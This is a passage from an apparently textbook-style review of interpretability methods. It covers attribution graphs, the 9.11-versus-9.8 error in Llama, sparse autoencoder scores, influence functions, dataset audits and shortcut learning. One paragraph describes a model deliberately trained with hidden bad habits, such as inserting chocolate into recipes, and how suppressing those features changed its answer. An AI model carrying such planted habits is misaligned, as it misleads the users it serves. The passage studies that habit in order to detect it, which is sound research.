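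Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the swap in Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google. After the swap, "Sacramento" had a probability of 30%, and "Austin" had fallen from 44% to 9%. The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original activation. These are large changes, so the result is stronger evidence that the features can control the answer than that they normally do. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

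A graph can also help trace an unwanted influence. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model deliberately trained to have bad habits, such as recommending chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features related to the trained habits in general contributed weakly to this answer, while features for ordinary cooking contexts, such as herbs, contributed more strongly and connected directly to "chocolate". Yet suppressing the features for the trained habits changed the answer to "vegetables". A small contribution can determine the answer if the alternatives are close, so the size of an edge doesn't show whether removing it will change the outcome.

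### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues found an example when their 18-layer model completed the invented acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt supplied the "N" and the model added "DAG", but the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns. Their interventions also hold those patterns fixed, so they can't detect such an effect.

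The error terms create another gap. They contain whatever the transcoder did not capture, and nobody can interpret them. They also have no incoming edges, so a chain traced back to one stops there. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important steps when much of its total influence comes from error terms.

Some of the tests are also weaker than they look. Lindsey and colleagues intervene by holding the network's earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees that some effects on other features agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

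Even there, the experiments can match the graph only partly. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one route that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. This supports a separate route for the last digit. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

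Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph also explains only one prompt, and Hanna and colleagues regard the problem of combining many graphs to explain a whole task as unsolved.

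### Why a model calls 9.11 larger than 9.8

Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Researchers have intervened on its neurons and its attention layers to explain why, and others have studied how such models represent numbers. The results suggest three different causes.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the error as a case study in *Monitor*, a demonstration by the research organisation Transluce. Their software groups a model's active neurons by the kind of text that usually activates them and flags groups that seem out of place. For this question, it flagged neurons associated with Bible verses and with dates, including that of the 11 September attacks. The connection is plausible because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September.

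Silencing 500 of the Bible-verse neurons raised accuracy on 1,280 comparisons from 55% to 76%, while silencing random neurons changed it little. A combined intervention reached 77% according to the text and 79% according to the table, only slightly better than silencing the Bible-verse neurons alone.

Silencing random neurons is a useful control because it rules out the possibility that silencing any 500 neurons would help, but it doesn't show that the Bible has anything to do with the error. A neuron that responds to Bible verses may respond to many kinds of text with two numbers separated by a punctuation mark, and its label describes only the examples that someone inspected. A stricter control would silence 500 neurons that are equally active on the same numbers but have unrelated labels. About a quarter of the comparisons were still wrong after the Bible-verse neurons were silenced, so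 those neurons can be only part of the explanation.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the error depended on the prompt's format. The version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions answered wrongly when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it, but correctly when only "Answer:" followed the question. Sandoval then looked for a place in the network where copying activations from the successful run into the failing one would repair the answer.

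Copying everything from one of the later layers produced gibberish. Copying only the attention layer's output worked at layer 10 but failed at the layers before and after it. Each attention layer in this model has 32 heads, which gather information from other tokens in parallel. According to Sandoval, any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads in layer 10 were enough for a complete repair, seven were never enough, and the odd-numbered heads never helped.

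Sandoval also tested and rejected an earlier possible cause. In the failing format, tokens belonging to the format itself accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output, compared with 59.4% in the working format, but shifting this share between 40% and 60% had no effect on the error.

### How much the repair shows

The repair is less certain than Sandoval's figures suggest. The study reports success in 1,000 of 1,000 runs, with a confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. But every run used the same prompt, a fixed random seed and temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely next token. The runs amount to one observation repeated 1,000 times. The interval shows that the computer gives repeatable results, but not whether the repair works with other numbers or wordings.

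Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, again in both formats. The table below adds the answer a model would give if it compared the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, which is an obvious way to make this mistake.

| Pair | Larger, if digits after the point are whole numbers | Answer in the failing format | Repaired at layer 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.11 (wrong) | Wrong | Yes |
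| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.12 (wrong) | Correct | Nothing to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.85 (wrong) | Correct | Nothing to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.25 (wrong) | Correct | Nothing to repair |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.11 (wrong) | Wrong | No |

The model failed on two of the five pairs, and the intervention repaired one of them. Sandoval nevertheless describes the intervention as successful for four of five pairs. A model that always treated the decimals as whole numbers would have got all five pairs wrong, but this one got three right without the intervention. Both pairs that failed contain ".11". With so few examples this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the particular numbers matter as well as the format.

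The paper also contradicts itself. In the main text, Sandoval says the "Q:" and "A:" format always fails, but an appendix gives a prompt in that format as the one that always succeeds. One figure shows each even-numbered head repairing the error by itself, but a table reports that single heads never do. In a comparison with other models, Sandoval also says each model ran ten times, yet reports error rates such as 85% and 25%, which ten runs can't produce.

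The claim about even and odd heads needs especially strong evidence. Sandoval says the tests covered every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, with 50 trials each. That comes to about 6.6 million runs, but Sandoval reports a total computing time of four to five hours, which would require more than 360 runs a second. Heads are also numbered arbitrarily. If 16 of the 32 heads could help with the repair and were scattered at random, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones is about 1 in 600 million. An indexing error in the code would be a more ordinary explanation, and rerunning the experiment could check for one.

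Even a sound repair would not show that these heads compare numbers. The successful and failing runs contained the same two numbers and differed only in format, so Sandoval may have copied only information about the format, which later layers then used. The repair is best treated as a clue to where the format affects the answer.

### Numbers stored digit by digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied how two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, represent whole numbers. They noticed that when Llama 3 8B added several numbers, its errors were often a single wrong digit. If the correct sum is 833, for example, 633 is a more typical error than 834. If the model stored each number as a single quantity with some noise, small errors would be the most common.

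They then trained probes, which are simple models that predict information from a network's activations. Each probe placed one digit on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, so that 9 is next to 0. On average across the layers from the third onwards, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes that placed the whole number on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

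A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether Llama uses it, Levy and Geva reversed a digit's position on its circle, which should change the digit by 5 and turn 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half its answers were at least close. Replacing the number at random would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the digits do affect the output. But because exact success was uncommon, the model may also use other representations, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

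Their experiments covered only whole numbers and left fractions to later work. Storing digits separately would explain the error with 9.11 only if the model also lined the digits up wrongly, because comparing the first digit after each point, 1 and 8, gives the right answer. Llama's vocabulary has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so the model can treat "11" as one number with a tens digit and a units digit. If it compares this with "8" as a whole number, 11 is larger. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the three correct answers in Sandoval's table show that it can't be true every time.

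### What would decide between the accounts

The accounts are compatible. They could describe different parts of one causal chain: the format might change what the attention heads in layer 10 pass on, this might activate the neurons for verses and dates, and those neurons might push the model towards treating the digits after the point as whole numbers. The accounts could also describe separate influences that happen to produce the same wrong answer.

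The tests from the cow example could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher could apply Sandoval's repair and measure whether the Bible-verse neurons become less active. If they do, the researcher could apply the repair again while holding those neurons at their level in the failing run. If the error returns, the repair works through the neurons. If the answer stays correct, the repair works by another route.

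These tests need the same model, the same prompt formats and the same large set of comparisons. The set should include pairs such as 9.8 and 9.91, where the number with more digits is larger. Otherwise, an intervention that only makes the model choose shorter numbers more often would look like an improvement in its arithmetic.

To test the digit account, a researcher needs a case where it makes a distinct prediction. The researcher could ask a model whether 9.41 or 9.8 is larger, then use Levy and Geva's method to change the 4 to a 9 inside the network. A model that uses place value should switch its answer from 9.8 to the altered number, now 9.91. A model that treats the decimals as whole numbers should choose the altered number both before and after the change, because 41 and 91 are both larger than 8. Since the method gave the exact intended number in at most 15% of cases, the researcher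 would first have to confirm that each change had worked.

### How well scores for sparse features predict interventions

Sandoval also used a sparse autoencoder and labelled some of its features "magnitude comparator" and "decimal handler", but acknowledges that those labels are based on when the features were active, not on interventions. Researchers often rely on activity in this way. They choose features whose activity rises and falls with a behaviour across many prompts, then silence or strengthen them in the hope of changing the behaviour.

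Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why a regression can misidentify which numbers inside a network affect its output. In one of their examples, two numbers are equal on every ordinary prompt, and the output depends only on the second. The output rises by 1 whenever the first number does, so a regression gives the first number a coefficient of 1, even though changing that number alone has no effect. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two numbers would still be equal.

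They recommend scoring a specific intervention with gradients:

α = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H).

Here H is the network's activations, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to them, and ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output with respect to them. The dot product multiplies each activation's change by its gradient and adds up the results. The formula is a form of attribution patching, and it shows explicitly that a score depends on the particular intervention as well as the feature.

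Guo and colleagues tested the score on four language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. When they silenced single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of the cases where the output changed. A regression on the feature's activity was right in 17% to 35%. It did worse than guessing partly because it used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens, which counted as an error.

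The gradient was also better at choosing features. In 28 comparisons, the researchers strengthened features by as much as their highest observed activation and checked whether each method had ranked the one with the largest real effect first. The gradient score had done so 16 times, a more elaborate statistical test three times, and the size of the regression coefficient once. The gradient score still missed the most effective feature in 12 comparisons.

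Gradient scores become unreliable for large changes to a feature's activation. They were almost exact for very small changes and usually had the right sign for changes as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Engineers who multiply a feature's activation by ten, as in the swap from Texas to California, may therefore be making changes whose effects its score predicts poorly.

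### How stable the graphs are

The set of active features can also change during an intervention. Many sparse autoencoders use a TopK rule, which gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9, so the first two are active. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8, the second feature's activation drops from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph treats the set of active features as fixed, so it predicts only that the second will fall to 2.8.

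Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of autoencoders for the small language models Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Silencing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li also measured how far the standard graph's predictions were from the real changes in the features, on a scale where 0 is exact and predicting no change scores 1. The median error on the main pair was 0.739, only moderately better than predicting no change.

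Li's alternative, the margin graph, applies the predicted change to every score and then selects the top k again. This reduced the median error to 0.121. But in a test of subject-verb agreement, the margin graph predicted changes in the model's output less accurately than the standard graph. The features that switched on and off implied a larger change in the network's activations than actually occurred. Some of the switching therefore comes from the autoencoder's selection rule rather than the model's computation.

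The effect depends on the type of autoencoder. In a pair that keeps every feature with a positive score, features crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the change, compared with 73% to 84% for features that switched on or off in the TopK pairs. Anthropic's transcoders instead give each feature its own threshold. A feature can still jump when it crosses that threshold, but Li didn't test any models that use this rule.

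Li also trained several autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points. Transferring a graph from one autoencoder to another lost much of it when each kept only its own active features, and most of the loss was in features just below the cutoff. Because the language model was the same throughout, a feature that appears in one graph but not another may reflect a difference between the autoencoders. A group of features that reappears under several random starts, and changes the model's answer when silenced, is more likely to be a real step than any single node.

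To test one suspected feature, an engineer can change it and run the model again. This gives the exact effect, so a predicted one may be unnecessary, and in Li's timings it was faster than computing the margin graph.

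## Why scores do not reveal training history

An engineer can show that a network relies on a photographer's tag, and even trace the tag's effect through the network, without learning how the tag came to matter. Perhaps somebody mislabelled a few pictures, or one photographer supplied most of the horses. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, some networks even reacted to a mark that had never appeared in their training data. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and an attribution score doesn't show which one is right. The argument is short:

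1. An attribution score depends on the trained network, the input, the baseline and the settings of the method.
2. Different training histories can produce the same trained network.
3. Such histories therefore produce the same scores, so nobody can tell from the scores which of them took place.

Gradients, ablation, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values need only the network's outputs or how steeply they change with the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation and attribution graphs also use the parameters inside the network, so they can differ between two networks that compute the same function in different ways. None of these methods has the training labels or the training loss in its formula, so if two training histories end in the same parameters, the scores are the same.

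Work on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen examples from a trained model, supports the second premise. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains that two datasets are "forgeable" if training on either can feasibly give the same parameters, up to a small error at each step. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that if this error is zero, the two datasets can produce exactly the same set of models. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) restates a theorem that some datasets with no examples in common produce identical parameter updates throughout training. For such a pair, even copies of the network saved at every step would not show which dataset it was trained on.

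Exact coincidences are probably rare in large networks unless someone arranges them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) points out that even minor changes to the training data can produce qualitatively different models, and suggests that statistical tests could expose forged batches of data. But those tests examine the batches themselves, which attribution scores don't include.

### Two datasets and one cow score

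The cow score is simple enough to show what goes missing. Suppose an engineer trains a model of the form

cow score = w₁ × shape + w₂ × grass

to match target scores, and that grass can now be negative in pictures with less green than usual. Dataset A has two examples, written as (shape, grass) → target: (1, 0) → 1 and (0, 1) → 3. They give w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3 directly. Dataset B has (1, 1) → 4 and (1, −1) → −2, so w₁ + w₂ = 4 and w₁ − w₂ = −2. Adding these equations gives w₁ = 1, and subtracting them gives w₂ = 3.

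Both datasets therefore produce the weights (1, 3). With either dataset, shape scores 1 and grass scores 3 for a picture of a cow in a meadow, measured against a blank picture.

Suppose the engineer thinks grass has too much influence, deletes one training example and trains again. Many pairs of weights fit the single remaining example. The table uses the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent also finds this pair when a linear model's weights start at zero.

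| Dataset | Weights with both examples | Weights without the first | Weights without the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (2, 2) |

Deleting the second example removes A's reliance on grass. In B, it cuts the weight on grass by only a third and doubles the weight on shape.

The engineer would also look for a mistake in different places in the two datasets. In A, the whole weight on grass comes from one picture of a meadow without a cow, whose target of 3 is probably wrong. Changing that target to 0 gives the weights (1, 0). In B, both examples have the cow's shape, and the weight on grass comes from the difference between their targets, so the engineer would have to ask why a cow with little green around it has a target of −2.

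### What the scores can still suggest

However, some methods take their baseline from the training data. If the baseline is the average training example, it is (½, ½) for A and (1, 0) for B. The meadow cow's scores are then 0.5 for shape and 1.5 for grass in A, but 0 and 3 in B. Because the scores differ, they contain some information about the training data.

That information is only the average the engineer supplied, which anyone with the data could compute without a network. It also doesn't determine the repair. A third dataset, with (1, 2) → 7 and (1, −2) → −5, has the same average as B and again gives the weights (1, 3), so its scores match B's. Yet deleting its second example changes the weights to (1.4, 2.8), while the same deletion in B changes them to (2, 2).

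The other objection is that a pattern of scores can suggest what happened in training. It can, and this is one of the main uses of heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for photographers' tags in the horse pictures because a heatmap had highlighted one. Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier that could often detect from a single heatmap whether a network had learned an artificial shortcut.

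Both cases depended on further information. The heatmap pointed to the tags, but somebody had to count them in the pictures to learn how common they were. The classifier had learned from networks whose training history the researchers already knew. Knowledge of how people usually collect photographs can make one explanation more likely than another. A score can add to that evidence only if the explanations predict different networks, because otherwise it is equally likely under each and leaves the odds unchanged.

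### Scoring the training examples

To learn where a weight came from, an engineer has to include the training data in the calculation, as training-data attribution does. In *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse describe a chain from training data to weights, activations and output. They treat training-data attribution and the study of a model's internal steps as separate levels of explanation.

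Deleting an example and training again measures its effect directly, but requires a complete training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from one trained model. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the score as

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training example, z′ is the prediction to explain, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z changes with the network's parameters. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H estimates how the parameters would shift if z were removed from training, and multiplying the result by ∇L(z′) gives the estimated effect on the loss for z′. With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing z would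 increase the loss on z′, so z was helpful.

For a network with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers use approximations. The simplest leaves H out and compares the directions of the two gradients:

gradient similarity = ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z) / (‖∇L(z′)‖ × ‖∇L(z)‖).

Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of two examples, z and z′. If it is positive, a small training step on z would also reduce the loss on z′, and if it is negative, the step would increase that loss. Similarity to the gradient of a photograph can therefore identify helpful and harmful training examples, but it describes the effect of the next small step, not the effect of removing an example from the whole training run.

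*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an influence score is undefined until someone chooses which behaviour to explain, how to change the data and how the model responds to the change. The researchers tested this with a simple classifier of clothing pictures, for which they could compute the exact quantities, so the differences they found did not come from approximation. Ranking the training examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. The ranking based on one further training step was almost unrelated to the ranking based on letting the parameters settle at a new optimum. Measuring a class's raw output score instead of the loss also changed the ranking.

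In the extreme case of the two cow datasets, the model fits every example exactly, so each training gradient is 0 and the influence function gives every example a score of 0. That score is correct for slightly changing how much an example counts in training, because the model would still fit every example, but it is wrong for deleting an example, which changes the model's weights substantially.

### From training images to regions within them

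A high score for a training picture doesn't show which part of the picture mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address this by applying feature attribution to the influence score itself. They first derive an exact version for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty λ on large weights. The contribution of feature k of training example i to a prediction is

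yᵢ × xᵢₖ × (Mx)ₖ, with M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

Here yᵢ is the example's target, xᵢₖ is its value for the feature, x is the input to explain, I is the identity matrix, and X contains all the training inputs. With no penalty, M leaves x unchanged for dataset A and halves it for dataset B, so the meadow cow's score of 4 divides as follows.

| Training example | Contribution through shape | Contribution through grass |
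|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) → 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A: (0, 1) → 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B: (1, 1) → 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B: (1, −1) → −2 | −1 | 1 |

In both datasets the columns add up to 1 and 3, which are the ordinary attribution scores. Feature attribution gives only these totals and leaves out the training history in the rows. Deleting an example here removes its row and leaves the other row unchanged. Without B's second example, the totals are 2 and 2, as in the retrained model. They match exactly because the two examples in each dataset are at right angles, and the match wouldn't hold in general.

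Deep networks have no such formula, so Bacha and George use gradient similarity to compare a training image with a test image. They compute the gradient of this similarity with respect to each pixel of the training image, which shows where a small change would alter the similarity most. They then average the maps over noisy copies of the training image, as SmoothGrad does. The map for a training image depends on which prediction is being explained. For one training image containing a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog.

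To test the maps, the researchers trained a small network on 90% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. They chose 50 test images at random and, for each, the 20 most helpful pictures from the other 10%. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each picture, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one more step on the masked picture. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels.

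| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, highest-scoring pixels | Change in test loss, random pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The highest-scoring pixels were more helpful than random ones at every level from 10% to 60%, so the maps contain information about the next training step. Bacha and George describe the test as masking and retraining, but they never retrained the network from scratch. The masked pictures also came from outside the original training set, so the experiment can't show which pixels had shaped the network. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 1,000 pairs of pictures were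 independent, although each test image appears in 20 of them.

### A red patch missing from the test picture

In another experiment, Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the lower right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often misclassified the sheep as cows. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights influential regions of an image, mostly marked the sheep. It couldn't mark the square because the square wasn't in the test pictures.

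In training feature attribution, the training pictures with the highest gradient similarity were sheep with red squares, and their maps highlighted the square. Ordinary feature attribution could also have exposed the square if an engineer had used a marked sheep as the baseline, just as using an empty meadow exposed the missing grass in the beach photograph. But the engineer would have had to suspect the square first, which isn't necessary when examining the training pictures.

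A larger version used pictures of dogs, ships and cars. Bacha and George added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures, in 17 steps, and trained a new network each time. As more dog pictures had the patch, the networks more often mistook patched ships for dogs and did worse on dogs without a patch. For each network, they took five patched ships and the ten most harmful training images for each ship. They then measured what share of the top 10% of pixels in the resulting maps lay inside the patch. This share also rose as more dog pictures had the patch.

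This makes a coincidence unlikely, but the patch was a plain coloured square in a fixed position, and Clark and colleagues found that conspicuous marks get high scores even in networks that haven't learned them as shortcuts. A useful control would put the same patch on an equal proportion of images in each of the three classes. The maps should then highlight it much less.

Engineers can also use the method on a single error. When a network mistook a sheep for a dog, one of the most harmful training images showed both animals, and the map highlighted the dog. An engineer could crop or relabel that image, but would not discover this option from a heatmap of the misclassified sheep.

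### How far the estimates can be trusted

Bacha and George chose gradient similarity partly because it selected training images that looked like the test image, while influence functions often returned unusual ones. An explanation is easier to accept when the images look alike, but odd or mislabelled images can also affect a network strongly. Only training the network without the selected images can show whether they mattered.

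Deep networks also break the assumptions behind the influence formula. It requires parameters at a true minimum of the training loss, where any small change to them increases the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues note that engineers rarely train networks that far, and that the usual correction to H changes what the score measures. Even exact retraining is a noisy standard, because its result depends partly on chance. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that popular estimates have often matched the results of real retraining poorly, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) summarises similar findings about reweighting or filtering data for large language models.

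Redundant examples are another problem. If dataset A contained two copies of (0, 1) → 3, deleting either would change nothing, while deleting both would eliminate the weight on grass. Single-feature ablation failed in the same way on the two marks in the horse photograph. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that many methods score a group by adding up its members' scores, which ignores such interactions and can overcount near-duplicates.

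Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the relevant training data in language models. They chose four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, such as which city is a country's capital. They trained pairs of small models, one on all the text and one on the text without the sentences that contained the pattern or fact. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences had made a difference on these items, so a good method should rank those sentences highly.

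With the largest training set, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the target pattern for phrases such as "There are few cars". For reflexive words such as "himself", the best figure was only 30%, while BM25, a standard keyword search, found them every time. For facts, the best figures were 35% in a general collection of text and 26% in Wikipedia. K-FAC, a method that approximates H, did best on all four grammatical patterns, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods. This is a reason for caution about maps built on gradient similarity, though it doesn't settle which method suits photographs.

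These figures also depended on having a correct and a wrong answer to compare, because each score was the difference between a sentence's influence on each. An engineer investigating a new behaviour may have no such pair, and for two of the four grammatical patterns, scores for the correct answer alone weren't enough.

A sentence without the target pattern may still have contributed to the behaviour. For example, the study suggests that "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "himself" in "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. Some of those sentences may have helped, and others may have been ranked highly by mistake. To find out, the researchers would have to remove them and retrain the model.

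The training runs also show that the obvious examples aren't always necessary. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences of the text. After the researchers removed the relevant sentences and trained a new model, it still got about 400 of those facts right. The filter may have missed some wordings, and the model may have guessed some answers from related facts. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* describes an image generator that produced pictures of SpongeBob although its training data contained none. Tracing a behaviour to a short list of examples can therefore be the wrong goal, since many examples may each contribute a little to it.

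It is still unclear whether these methods work better than a simple search. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a keyword search method, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. Researchers still use influence functions on real questions. Jin and Harrasse describe a project that traces a language model's political framings to particular training documents. Given the error rates in controlled tests, an engineer should treat the documents identified this way as candidates to remove or edit before retraining.

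### Checking the dataset before training

An engineer can also look for likely shortcuts in the dataset before training a model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues developed an audit for this purpose, called G-AUDIT, in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026). The audit measures two things about each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image.

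Utility measures how much an attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label, given the attribute),

where H now stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The cat and dog pictures used by Clark and colleagues give a simple example. With equal numbers of each animal, the uncertainty is 1 bit. In the class-linked version, a marked picture shows a dog 80% of the time and an unmarked one shows a cat 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits. The watermark's utility is therefore 0.28 bits, before the audit's correction for chance. In the balanced version it is 0. The heatmaps barely distinguished the networks trained on these two versions, but a count of watermarks separates the datasets at once.

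Detectability measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the image or text itself. A hospital's name may predict a disease, but it can't become a shortcut if nothing in the image reveals the hospital. Drenkow and colleagues measure detectability by training a separate network to predict the attribute and testing it on examples it wasn't trained on. If the disease affects the image, this network might predict the attribute from signs of the disease, so they train one network for each label. If the input instead determines the label, separating the examples by label would introduce collider bias, so they use a single network.

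They applied the audit to 25,331 pictures of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The image's year and original size were the clearest risks, although neither has anything to do with cancer. They probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. The networks could predict the original size even after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so other traces of it must have remained.

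To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark with a chosen utility to the training images, trained a classifier, and tested it on images in which the mark always appeared with the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the year and image size, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the mark kept its usual relation to the label. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and its relation to the label reversed completely.

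There is some evidence that detectability predicts what a trained model will encode. In intensive-care records of 34,386 patients, highly detectable attributes were usually easy to recover from inside a network trained to predict death, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92. *Data AUDIT* (2023) used hundreds of trained models to check that an earlier version of the audit could identify nearly invisible artefacts that bias a classifier. However, information that researchers can recover from a network may have no effect on its output, so the correlations don't show that the model relied on those attributes.

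An attribute can score highly on both measures and still be a proper basis for the prediction, as a genuine symptom would be, so Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to experts in the field. The experts must also decide which attributes to record, because the audit can't test any they leave out. It would have missed the photographers' tags on the horse pictures, because nobody had noticed them. Even a correct warning about the camera means only that the data allow a network to rely on it, and a particular network may or may not learn to do so during training.

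## Why training favours some features

An audit of the dataset can list the shortcuts a network might learn, but features that predict the label equally well can still have very different influence on the network's output. Even a model with two weights shows how training can cause this.

### A larger feature gets more influence

Suppose two marks always appear together on horse pictures, so they predict "horse" equally well. In the numbers the model receives, one mark has an amplitude of 1 and the other an amplitude of 3, perhaps because it is brighter. The model is

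output = w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 3.

The target is 1, the loss is the squared error, and both weights start at 0. At each step, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error times the feature's amplitude, so w₂ grows three times as fast as w₁. When w₁ reaches c, w₂ is 3c and the output is c + 3 × 3c = 10c. Training stops when the output is 1, so c = 0.1 and the final weights are (0.1, 0.3).

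The small mark then contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the output, and the large mark contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The large mark supplies 90% of the output even though it is no better a predictor. Its amplitude counts twice because it makes the weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that weight.

Other weights, such as (1, 0) or (0.25, 0.25), fit the target just as well. As with the cow datasets, gradient descent from zero finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) cites proofs that gradient descent on linear models generally converges to a solution of this kind or to one with the largest margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary.

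With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients correctly gives the marks scores of 0.1 and 0.9, but the scores don't show that amplitude caused the difference. Suppose both marks had an amplitude of 1 and the weights started at −0.4 and 0.4. Training would raise each weight by 0.5, to 0.1 and 0.9, and the scores would be the same. To test whether amplitude was the cause, an engineer would have to rescale the large mark to 1 and retrain with both weights starting at zero. Both weights would end at 0.5.

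Amplitude matters less in the long run if the marks sometimes disagree. Suppose each mark is positive or negative, the small one always matches the label, and the large one matches it 90% of the time. The best linear model ignores the large mark, and gradient descent eventually finds that model. But after the first small step, the large mark contributes 7.2 times as much as the small one. If the engineer stops training early, the model will still rely on the large, less accurate mark.

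### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that the example combines: predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input and use it. To vary them independently, they generated data with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more predictive. They increased the shortcut's availability by giving it a larger amplitude.

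Because they had generated the data, they knew the best possible classifier. They scored how closely a model's decisions followed the shortcut alone, minus how closely they followed the core feature alone, and defined

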